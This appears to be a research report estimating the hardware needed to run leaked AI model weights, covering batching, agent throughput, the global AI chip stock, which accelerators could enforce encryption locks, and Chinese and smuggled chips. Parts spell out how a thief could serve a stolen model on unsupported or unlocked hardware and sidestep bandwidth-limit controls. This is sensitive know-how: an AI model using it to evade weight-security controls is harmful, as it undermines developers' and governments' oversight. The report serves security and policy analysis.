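Any estimate of who could run a leaked model has to count memory as well as computing speed. H100-equivalents measure only peak operations per second, so an M3 Ultra Mac, at 26 trillion, counts as about a seventy-fifth of an H100. But the Mac can hold a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 in memory, which is too large for the 80 GB on a single H100.

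Larger models need more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits it needs at least 1,400 GB, more than two servers of eight A100s can hold, and it would run at no more than about 10 tokens a second on a CPU server with 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, although vLLM's test used 16. Some new models are smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters, with only 16 billion active. At 4 bits it takes up 276 GB and would run at no more than about 62 tokens a second on the same CPU server.

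### Serving many users from one copy

A machine that runs a model for one person at 20 tokens a second can usually produce far more tokens in total by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The processor then reads a weight once and applies it to every request that needs it.

With a mixture-of-experts model, the gain is small at first because different requests need different experts. Suppose each request picks its eight of Kimi K2's 384 experts at random. One request uses 8 experts in a layer, and two use nearly 16 on average, so the processor has to read almost twice as much. With 64 requests, about 284 experts are in use. With 600, practically every expert is in use and the machine reads all 500 GB at each step, but it produces 600 tokens, so it reads less than 1 GB per token. Real requests overlap somewhat more because some experts are chosen more often than others.

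Measurements follow the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of users from one to two, total output rose from 21.5 to 33.6 tokens a second, and each user's speed fell to 16.8. With six users, total output was only 1.61 times the single-user rate.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution*, used much larger batches, of up to 600 requests, on machines with a single GPU. At each layer, their program sends experts to the GPU if they are busy enough to be worth sending and leaves the rest to the CPU. One of their machines had 512 GB of main memory and an RTX A6000, a workstation card of the same generation as the A100. It produced 140 tokens a second in total from 4-bit DeepSeek-R1, which is less than a quarter of a token a second for each request. That is too slow for chat but fine for work that can wait overnight,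 such as generating training data or summarizing many documents.

| Hardware | Model and precision | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second each | Tokens per second in total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC CPUs, RTX 5090 cards | DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 2 | 16.8 | 33.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| One A6000, 512 GB main memory | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 360 | 0.3 | 114 | Xu and colleagues |
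| One A6000, 512 GB main memory | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 600 | 0.2 | 140 | Xu and colleagues |
| One H100, 1,152 GB main memory | Kimi K2, 4-bit | 30 to 600 | 1.5 to 0.5 | 44 to 300 | Xu and colleagues |
| Eight H200s | Kimi K2.5/K2.6, 4-bit | 4 | 91 | 365 | SemiAnalysis |
| Eight H200s | Kimi K2.5/K2.6, 4-bit | 64 | 16.7 | 1,067 | SemiAnalysis |
| Four B200s | Kimi K2.5/K2.6, 4-bit | 64 | 32.2 | 2,060 | SemiAnalysis |

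Eight A100s should be much slower than the H200s, because an A100 reads its memory at about 2,000 GB/s, compared with 4,800 GB/s for an H200. If speed were proportional to memory bandwidth, four users would each get about 38 tokens a second. Serving 64 users would be harder, because the weights leave much less memory for their caches.

Batching also makes tokens much cheaper. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of an H200 at $1.41 an hour, or $11.28 for a server of eight. At that rate, the money Geerling's four Macs cost would cover almost five months on such a server, which produces about 35 times as many tokens when it is busy. The Macs make sense for someone who wants a single private copy, but they would be very poor value for someone who wants to sell access to a stolen model or run a large fraud with it.

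### A thousand agents and a million

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, taking many steps and using tools. It loads the hardware like a user who sends prompts without pausing. Agents also read a lot, including files, web pages and their own earlier work. SemiAnalysis tested prompts of 8,192 tokens with answers of 1,024, a ratio of eight tokens read to each one written.

If eight H200s serve 64 agents at 16.7 tokens a second each, a thousand agents need 16 such servers, or 128 GPUs. A million agents need 125,000 GPUs, which cost around $176,000 an hour. Each server's 64 agents share one copy of the weights, so a million agents need only about 15,600 copies.

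Larger clusters can do much better. LMSYS, the research group behind SGLang, spread DeepSeek over 96 H100s so that each GPU held only some of the experts and served them to a very large number of users. It also gave the reading of prompts and the writing of answers to separate machines. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a server of eight GPUs reads 52,300 tokens a second or writes 22,300. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second and reads 160 would then need

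20 ÷ 22,300 + 160 ÷ 52,300 ≈ 0.004 servers.

A thousand agents need about 32 H100s, and a million need about 32,000. More than three-quarters of the work is reading. Agents often reread the same text, and a server that keeps the KV cache can skip much of the rereading. If caching removed all of the reading, about 7,200 H100s would be enough for a million agents.

LMSYS ran similar tests on two other NVIDIA chips, the H20, a weaker GPU made for the Chinese market, and the more powerful GB200. *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server with eight H20s reads 16,500 tokens a second and writes 5,700. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that each GPU in a rack of 72 reads 26,156 tokens a second and writes 13,386. The table applies the same calculation to both chips, again with eight tokens read for each one written.

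| Hardware | Speed per agent (tokens per second) | For 1,000 agents | For 1 million agents | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 racks | 20 | 8 GPUs | 7,600 GPUs | LMSYS |
| H100 cluster | 20 | 32 GPUs | 32,000 GPUs | LMSYS |
| B200s in groups of four | 32 | 64 GPUs | 62,500 GPUs | SemiAnalysis |
| H20 servers | 20 | 106 GPUs | 106,000 GPUs | LMSYS |
| H200s in groups of eight | 16.7 | 128 GPUs | 125,000 GPUs | SemiAnalysis |
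| CPU servers with RTX 5090 cards, two agents each | 16.8 | 500 servers | 500,000 servers | Wang and colleagues |

The figures in the table are rough. The models differ slightly, and the LMSYS rows use peak throughput, which operators reach by serving so many users at once that each may get fewer than 20 tokens a second. Faster agents would need more chips. Eight GB200s on their own would also be less efficient than a full rack. To an order of magnitude, a thousand agents need tens to hundreds of GPUs, and a million need roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

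Software and setup account for as much of the spread between the rows as the chips do. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that 25 days of software work raised the throughput of one AMD chip 7.7 times. A small shortage of memory can also make a big difference. For DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, with each user getting 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per GPU, while SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74, even though the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed. Much of the gap is probably due to the size of the weights, which take up 671 GB and fit in the memory of eight H200s but are slightly too big for eight H100s.

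A thief could use existing open-source software such as KTransformers, SGLang or vLLM. Their developers keep making these programs faster on both old and new hardware, so the amount of hardware needed to run a leaked model will probably fall for some time after the leak. If the model had an unusual, unpublished architecture, someone would first have to adapt the programs to it.

Even one person may want more than one agent. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K2.6 can split one task among 300 sub-agents working in parallel. At 64 agents per server, that would require five H200 servers, which is more than most individuals could afford but well within the budget of a medium-sized company or a criminal group.

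Agents also don't need to be in the same place. A large training run has to move huge amounts of data between its chips, but servers that each hold a full copy of a model can work independently, in different buildings or countries, and send only text. This weakens some proposals for controlling AI hardware. Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to limit the bandwidth into and out of groups of chips so that the groups cannot join a large training run. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and only enough outside bandwidth for text. If the chips were H200s, one such group could run a thousand agents on a stolen model without breaking the limit.

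## How many existing chips could not enforce a lock?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had delivered AI accelerators with about as much computing power as 20 million H100s. Roughly two-thirds of that power is in NVIDIA GPUs that support confidential computing, so a key server could in principle approve them. Most of the rest is in chips from Google, AMD and Amazon, whose capabilities are less clear. Confidential computing does not stop any of these chips from running weights that have leaked in plaintext.

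### Counting the world's AI chips

The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100e. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, by Epoch's Josh You, gave a newer figure of around 20 million. That figure probably describes the end of 2025, because Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, and Epoch's ownership data ran to December.

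Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the number from revenue. For NVIDIA, it takes the revenue from AI computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, and splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors. It then divides each part by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

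Google buys its accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch takes Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts what comes from networking equipment and other customers, and divides the remainder by an estimated price per TPU. It calculates that price by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging.

The results are uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon. In January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but a few weeks later Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million.

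The count of 20 million also leaves out many processors that could run a leaked model. It covers the main data-centre chips of NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Epoch AI has recently added the Chinese designer Cambricon. It excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, and treats sales of the L40, a cheaper NVIDIA data-centre GPU, as zero. Epoch also omits chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, because those companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. NVIDIA's sales before 2022 are missing too, which particularly affects the A100, a chip NVIDIA had been shipping since June 2020.

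Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its total, but this makes little difference because most of the stock is new. The chips it counted from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would have been only about 8% lower.

### The stock in late 2026

The total has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This replaces a January estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period included 2023, when quarterly sales rose about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin.

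Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers delivered another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. That would bring the stock to about 42 million by the end of September.

Two other figures suggest a similar total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The stock was about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025, so at that rate it would reach nearly 42 million a year later. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of 44 million in July. This estimate may be too high, because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction,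 while the 27% may not.

A reasonable estimate for early December 2026 is therefore 40 to 50 million H100e, though the true figure could be well above or below that range. The breakdown by chip ends in 2025, so the shares below refer to that year. Epoch's quarterly estimates, with Amazon's corrected figure and Voronoi's totals for the final quarter, add up to about 13.6 million H100e for NVIDIA, 3.8 million for Google, 1.2 million for AMD and 1.1 million for Amazon. Huawei accounts for most of the remaining 0.7 million.

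NVIDIA's share looks smaller if one counts chips instead of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, it had sold about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world by late 2025, but these provided more than 66% of the computing power. (The two totals of 20 million are a coincidence. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, and many TPUs count as a fifth of one.)

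The split among designers has probably not changed much since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. If total sales that quarter were about 9 million H100e, as the growth rate implies, Google's share was 22%, the same as at the end of 2025.

### Which chips could take part

In 2024, few kinds of accelerator had a TEE. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten and marked only NVIDIA's H100 and H200 as having one. The other eight included the A100, AMD's MI300, Google's TPU v4i, and chips from Cerebras, Groq, Qualcomm and Tesla.

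That comparison is now out of date, so a feature missing in 2024 is weak evidence that newer chips lack it. It was made too early to include Blackwell, which by the end of 2025 provided more computing power than the whole Hopper generation. NVIDIA now lists confidential computing as a feature of its three latest chip families. The comparison included no Amazon chips, and its only TPU was a 2020 inference chip that makes up less than a thousandth of the TPU computing power sold since late 2022. Google has introduced several TPU generations since that chip, and AMD has followed the MI300 with the MI325X, MI350X and MI355X.

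The table counts an existing chip as capable of enforcing a lock only if the maker's documentation shows that it has a protected area covering the accelerator's own memory and can produce an attestation that the developer's key server can check. Security features on the host CPU alone are not enough.

| Chips | H100e sold by end of 2025 | Share of total | Evidence of TEE and attestation | Could they enforce a lock on encrypted weights? |
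|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 0.3 million since 2022 | 2% | No TEE | No |
| NVIDIA H100 and later | 13.3 million | 65% | NVIDIA documents both | Yes, if the operator turns the feature on and the parties trust NVIDIA |
| Google TPUs | 3.8 million | 18% | No TEE on the v4i, according to Clifford and colleagues, who did not cover later versions | Not established for later versions |
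| AMD accelerators | 1.2 million | 6% | No TEE on the MI300 in 2024 | Not the MI300 on that evidence, and not established for later models |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 million | 6% | Not in the 2024 comparison | Not established |
| Specialized chips from Cerebras, Groq, Qualcomm and others | Not counted | – | No TEE on the models compared in 2024 | Not those models |
| Consumer GPUs | Not counted | – | Not in the 2024 comparison | Not established, and best treated as no |

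The figure for the H100 and later includes about 0.3 million H100e of H800s and H20s, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The missing 3% is Huawei's chips, which have to be considered separately.

For encrypted weights, at least 1.1 million H100e could not enforce a lock, or about 6% of the stock outside China's own designs. That figure counts only the A100 generation and the AMD and Google models that Clifford and colleagues marked as having no TEE. If none of the uncertain chips can enforce a lock either, the total rises to about 6.5 million, or a third of the stock. Most of the difference depends on TPUs, so better information about Google's recent chips would narrow the range far more than a careful search for old A100s.

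The two-thirds in NVIDIA's newer chips is also a maximum, because sales figures do not show how many operators have turned on the protected mode. Even fewer of these chips would satisfy someone worried about physical attacks.

No chip family in the table has a documented refusal rule that would stop it from running plaintext weights. Refusal rules therefore cover close to none of the existing stock, regardless of which uncertain chips turn out to have TEEs.

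### Why developers cannot simply pick the right chips

A developer that wants full fleet coverage needs to cover only the chips that run its own model. This is still not easy, because the leading developers use many kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 30% of the world's stock.

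OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so they often have to use the chips those companies have installed. The cloud companies also control the firmware and the buildings.

If Trainium chips could not enforce the lock, a model restricted to chips that could would be shut out of a large part of Anthropic's compute, and possibly most of it. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips running at the end of 2025. At two-thirds of an H100 each, they come to about 0.7 million H100e, or nearly 60% of Anthropic's estimated total. Given Epoch's range for that total, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Anthropic also uses TPUs in Google's cloud, and Epoch lists it as the user of Colossus 1, a large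 data centre owned by SpaceXAI.

The developer could then keep the locked model off unsupported chips. If only one model needed the lock, those chips could still run the others. Anthropic, for example, could serve its most capable model on NVIDIA GPUs and its older ones on Trainium. But it would lose the freedom to move work to whichever chips were idle, which is valuable when compute is scarce. Training the model on unsupported chips would also leave plaintext weights on them for months before the lock existed.

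An exemption would avoid the loss of capacity, but would give plaintext weights to every exempt chip. In the earlier example, the exempt 5% of the fleet accounted for more than 80% of the leak risk. Here the exemption might cover more than half of the fleet.

The other solution is equal support on every chip design in the fleet. Gekker and colleagues report that Amazon and Anthropic are working to bring confidential computing into production, so Trainium's support may improve. Each design would still need its own set of approved firmware fingerprints, and the developer would have to judge whether all the designs gave the same protection. Without a common attestation standard, the developer would have to repeat much of this work for each chipmaker.

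Chips with the same features would not all earn the same trust either. When an NVIDIA GPU in an Amazon data centre produces an attestation, the chipmaker and the host are separate companies. With Trainium, Amazon is both. When a TPU runs one of Google's own models, Google designs the chip, hosts it and holds the weights. This may be adequate for protecting Google's weights from thieves, but it gives much less assurance to a foreign government that wants to know whether Google is following an agreement, because Google would be vouching for its own conduct.

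Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. A TPU that relies partly on Google's guards and locked buildings for its security would lose that protection in a customer's data centre.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If these five companies adopted compatible security, most of the computing power that developers rent could support a lock. The other 29%, equivalent to close to 6 million H100s, would still be more than enough to run a leaked model on a very large scale.

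### Old chips become a smaller share but do not disappear

It is tempting to expect the problem of old chips to solve itself, because new ones arrive so quickly. As a share of the world's compute, it nearly has. If the total stock grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires the old chips, their share after t years is

share after t years = present share ÷ gᵗ.

The A100 and its Chinese-market version, the A800, are the clearest example, since NVIDIA stopped selling them at the end of 2023.

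| Date | A100s and A800s sold since 2022 | Share of counted computing power |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.73 million | 81% |
| End of 2023 | 1.02 million | 20% |
| End of 2024 | 1.02 million | 5% |
| End of 2025 | 1.02 million | 1.6% |
| September 2026, projected | 1.02 million | 0.8% |

The early shares are rough, because Epoch's count starts in 2022 and leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei until 2024. But the share clearly fell, by a factor of about 100 in less than four years, while the number of chips sold rose and then stayed the same.

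The A100s' falling share matters for mass use, and their share of the capacity to run AI agents is falling even faster than the table suggests. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. For running a single stolen copy, the absolute number of A100s matters instead. Roughly a million A100s would fill about 127,000 eight-chip servers. Any of those servers with the 80 GB version could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits.

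Some of these GPUs must have failed or gone into storage by now, but sales data don't show how many. Epoch's methodology gives a typical lifespan of three to six years, though *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial. With that lifespan, the last A100s, sold in late 2023, would wear out or leave service between late 2026 and late 2029. Anywhere from a small fraction to almost all of the GPUs in the table could still be working today.

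The evidence is better on how long chips remain useful for training frontier models. Epoch measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, for leading chips from NVIDIA's V100 onwards. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. This is weak evidence of when chips stop working, because owners retire them from frontier training when newer ones do more for the same money and electricity, and the old ones can go on answering requests for years. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Hopper chips, which NVIDIA began selling in 2022, still power some of the largest AI data centres in the United States. Chips can also pass to new users. SpaceXAI now rents other developers some of the capacity of Colossus 1, which was the world's largest AI data centre in late 2024.

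Growth in the stock of chips increases coverage only if the new chips can enforce the lock. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have about six times the computing power of all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022. If those TPUs lack the necessary features, they will add far more to the uncovered stock than the A100s did. They last three to six years, so many will still be running in 2030.

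## Would China's own accelerators enforce the lock?

Chinese-made chips provided between 4% and 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their makers have little reason to enforce a lock for a foreign developer, although they might do so under an agreement that bound both sides. China also has hundreds of thousands of smuggled NVIDIA chips. Most have the security hardware that a lock needs, but their owners have good reason to stay out of any scheme to enforce one.

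### The Chinese market

NVIDIA's share of data-centre accelerator shipments in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, and Huawei's reached 28%, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of the same data, puts total shipments at 2.008 million, which is consistent with NVIDIA's 34% share and its count of 678,000. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives comparable figures for 2025 from a different source. The table's 2026 counts for Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon are calculated from their percentage shares.

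| Supplier | Units, first half of 2026 | Share | Units, all of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 678,000 | 34% | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% | 265,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 100,000 | 5% | 116,000 | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | About 80,000 | 4% | 116,000 | 3% |
| Hygon | About 60,000 | 3% | 83,000 | 2% |
| All others | About 385,000 | 19% | 408,000 | 10% |

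NVIDIA's 34% share is hard to explain. Tom's Hardware reports that the company officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, and that Huang put its market share at zero in May. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected all foreign suppliers together to take 21% of China's AI server market in 2026. IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Smuggling on the scale of 2024 and 2025 could not account for 678,000 chips in six months, so the total may include many cheaper or older cards.

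Huawei's figures are on firmer ground. Epoch AI's separate estimate for 2025 was 800,000 units, almost the same as the number in the table.

### Many chips, less computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's share of the number of chips was about 18%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on Epoch's findings. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

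One reason is that American export controls led NVIDIA to design weaker chips for Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. Many domestic chips are no stronger. ChinaTalk counts 470,000 T-Head chips as 70,500 H100e, and 200,000 Kunlunxin chips as 25,800. Huawei's Ascend 910C is much stronger, at 0.77 H100e, but a B200 counts as about 2.5.

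These ratings can underestimate how useful a chip is for running models because they do not account for memory. In the LMSYS tests described earlier, an H20 did about 30% of an H100's work, twice what its rating suggests. Those tests do not support ChinaTalk's claim that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference.

Estimates of China's total vary mostly because they count different things. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the data leave out smuggled chips and every Chinese designer except Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world total, but this includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A chip's owner and host decide whether it enforces a lock, so the rented chips should be counted with their foreign hosts. Without them,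 ChinaTalk's figure is 1.8 million H100e, or 9%, close to Epoch's 10%.

The table divides those 1.8 million according to whether the chips could enforce a lock on encrypted weights.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share | Could they enforce a lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 701,000 | 39% | Not established |
| Other Chinese designs | 204,000 | 11% | Not established |
| Smuggled NVIDIA chips | 452,000 | 25% | Most could, if their owners took part |
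| NVIDIA H800 and H20, bought legally | 340,000 | 19% | Yes, if their owners took part |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800, bought legally | 101,000 | 6% | No |
| AMD chips | 22,000 | 1% | Not established |

The smuggling figure is very uncertain, and ChinaTalk doubts its overall total is accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. Even so, roughly 40% or more of the computing power in China seems to be in NVIDIA chips that could technically take part, and the main obstacle is who owns them.

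China's chip production is growing, but NVIDIA's is growing faster when measured by computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, while NVIDIA ships the equivalent of 23 million. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch expects it to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 could be equivalent to around a million H100s, or about 1% of NVIDIA's. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, it would be equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2% of NVIDIA's.

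Morgan Stanley is more optimistic about China's industry as a whole. It forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027 and meet 68% of domestic demand, up from 45% this year, according to 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). That forecast depends on a better supply of domestic HBM. On either view, the number of Chinese chips that could run a leaked model will keep rising, even if their share of the world's compute falls.

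### Performance on a leaked model

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, and it appears to use cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM. The 950DT has HBM and is better suited to generating answers. The table compares them with the older 910C and three NVIDIA chips.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit operations per second |
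|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3,200 GB/s | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB, or 96 GB in a smaller version | 4,000 GB/s | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | About 5 × 10¹⁵ |

The newer Ascends do less arithmetic than the 910C because Huawei made their silicon smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it increasingly depends on, produces too many defects in large chips.

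For a leaked model, the memory column matters most. Eight 910Cs or eight 950PRs have 1,024 GB of memory, enough to hold a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with about 400 GB to spare. If speed depended only on memory bandwidth, eight 910Cs would run two-thirds as fast as the eight H200s that SemiAnalysis tested, and eight 950PRs would run a third as fast. An Ascend may also be reasonable value. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, and at those prices the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

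Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips with a fast network, while an NVIDIA rack links 72 GPUs. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in a system due in late 2026 and 15,488 in one due a year later. Large systems suit mixture-of-experts models because each chip needs to hold only a few experts. But Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the 8,192-chip design performs when many distant chips exchange data at once.

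### Moving a model to Ascend

The weights don't need to change much to run on another make of chip, but the software does. Each operation in the model needs an efficient program for that chip, and other software has to divide the work and move data between chips. Huawei's platform for this, CANN, is much less mature than NVIDIA's CUDA, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

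DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek was still serving most of its tokens on Western hardware.

That failure is stronger evidence about training than about running a stolen model, which needs far fewer chips working together. The software has also improved. 东方财富网 reports that DeepSeek released open-source components for Ascend in late September 2026, and that Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip division, thinks new programming languages are eroding CUDA's advantage. Liao has an obvious interest in saying so, and Epoch still estimates that CANN is years behind. But for DeepSeek's models, at least, anyone can now build on the developer's published work.

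A thief with a leaked closed model would have to adapt this software to the model's architecture. A small criminal group might struggle and would probably prefer NVIDIA chips. A state could assign a team to the work, which would only have to be done once. Even if the result were poor and each Ascend did only a quarter as much as an H200, the 572,000 Ascends that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 could run more than a million agents.

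### Why Chinese companies would stay out

A chip with good memory and bandwidth may still be unable to protect a key or produce an attestation that outsiders can check. For now, Chinese accelerators are best grouped with Google's and Amazon's, as chips whose ability to do these things is not established.

Even a well-designed TEE on an Ascend would make little difference to an American developer. Huawei would hold the manufacturing keys behind every attestation, and a Chinese company or the government could have physical control of the machine. The developer would probably refuse to send its key, so the weights would stay encrypted. Chinese developers have more use for such a feature because they could sell locked models to customers at home, although those that already publish their weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, would have little to lock.

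Huawei would gain nothing by enforcing a lock imposed by Western companies alone, because its customers would not receive the keys however secure its chips were. Refusal rules would be worse for Huawei, since they would make its chips less useful than a competitor's chips without such rules.

Chinese buyers have their own reasons to avoid foreign chips that enforce the lock. A chip that needs a licence from an American company or regulator could stop working in a political dispute. In 2025 Chinese authorities raised concerns that NVIDIA's chips might contain backdoors, hidden functions that let an outsider spy on a chip or control it. NVIDIA denied that its chips have them. Buyers who worry about hidden controls are unlikely to welcome a rule that openly controls what the chip will run.

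Chinese policy also favours domestic chips for other reasons. IFP reported that regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened NVIDIA chip, ostensibly to encourage domestic alternatives. IFP expects China to keep creating demand for its own chips whatever the United States agrees to sell, for example by restricting American chips in critical infrastructure. Enforcement features in foreign chips would give regulators another argument for restricting them.

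Buyers should object less to encryption alone, since they can leave confidential computing off and run other models as usual. Chinese developers still choose NVIDIA hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch, and smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers who pay that much would probably not reject a chip because of a feature they can ignore.

### Smuggled chips

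American export controls have not kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought in over 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025. The figure is probably from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100 equivalents. That would be around 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

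Epoch estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers diverted, discounted the total for false or overstated allegations, and scaled it up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the second gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

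The low end is fairly secure because the known allegations already add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Most of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The high end depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

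Most smuggled chips could enforce a lock. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers, which have TEEs, and that those smuggled in 2025 were split roughly evenly between Hopper and the newer Blackwell. A100s and other chips without a TEE probably make up less than a tenth of the total.

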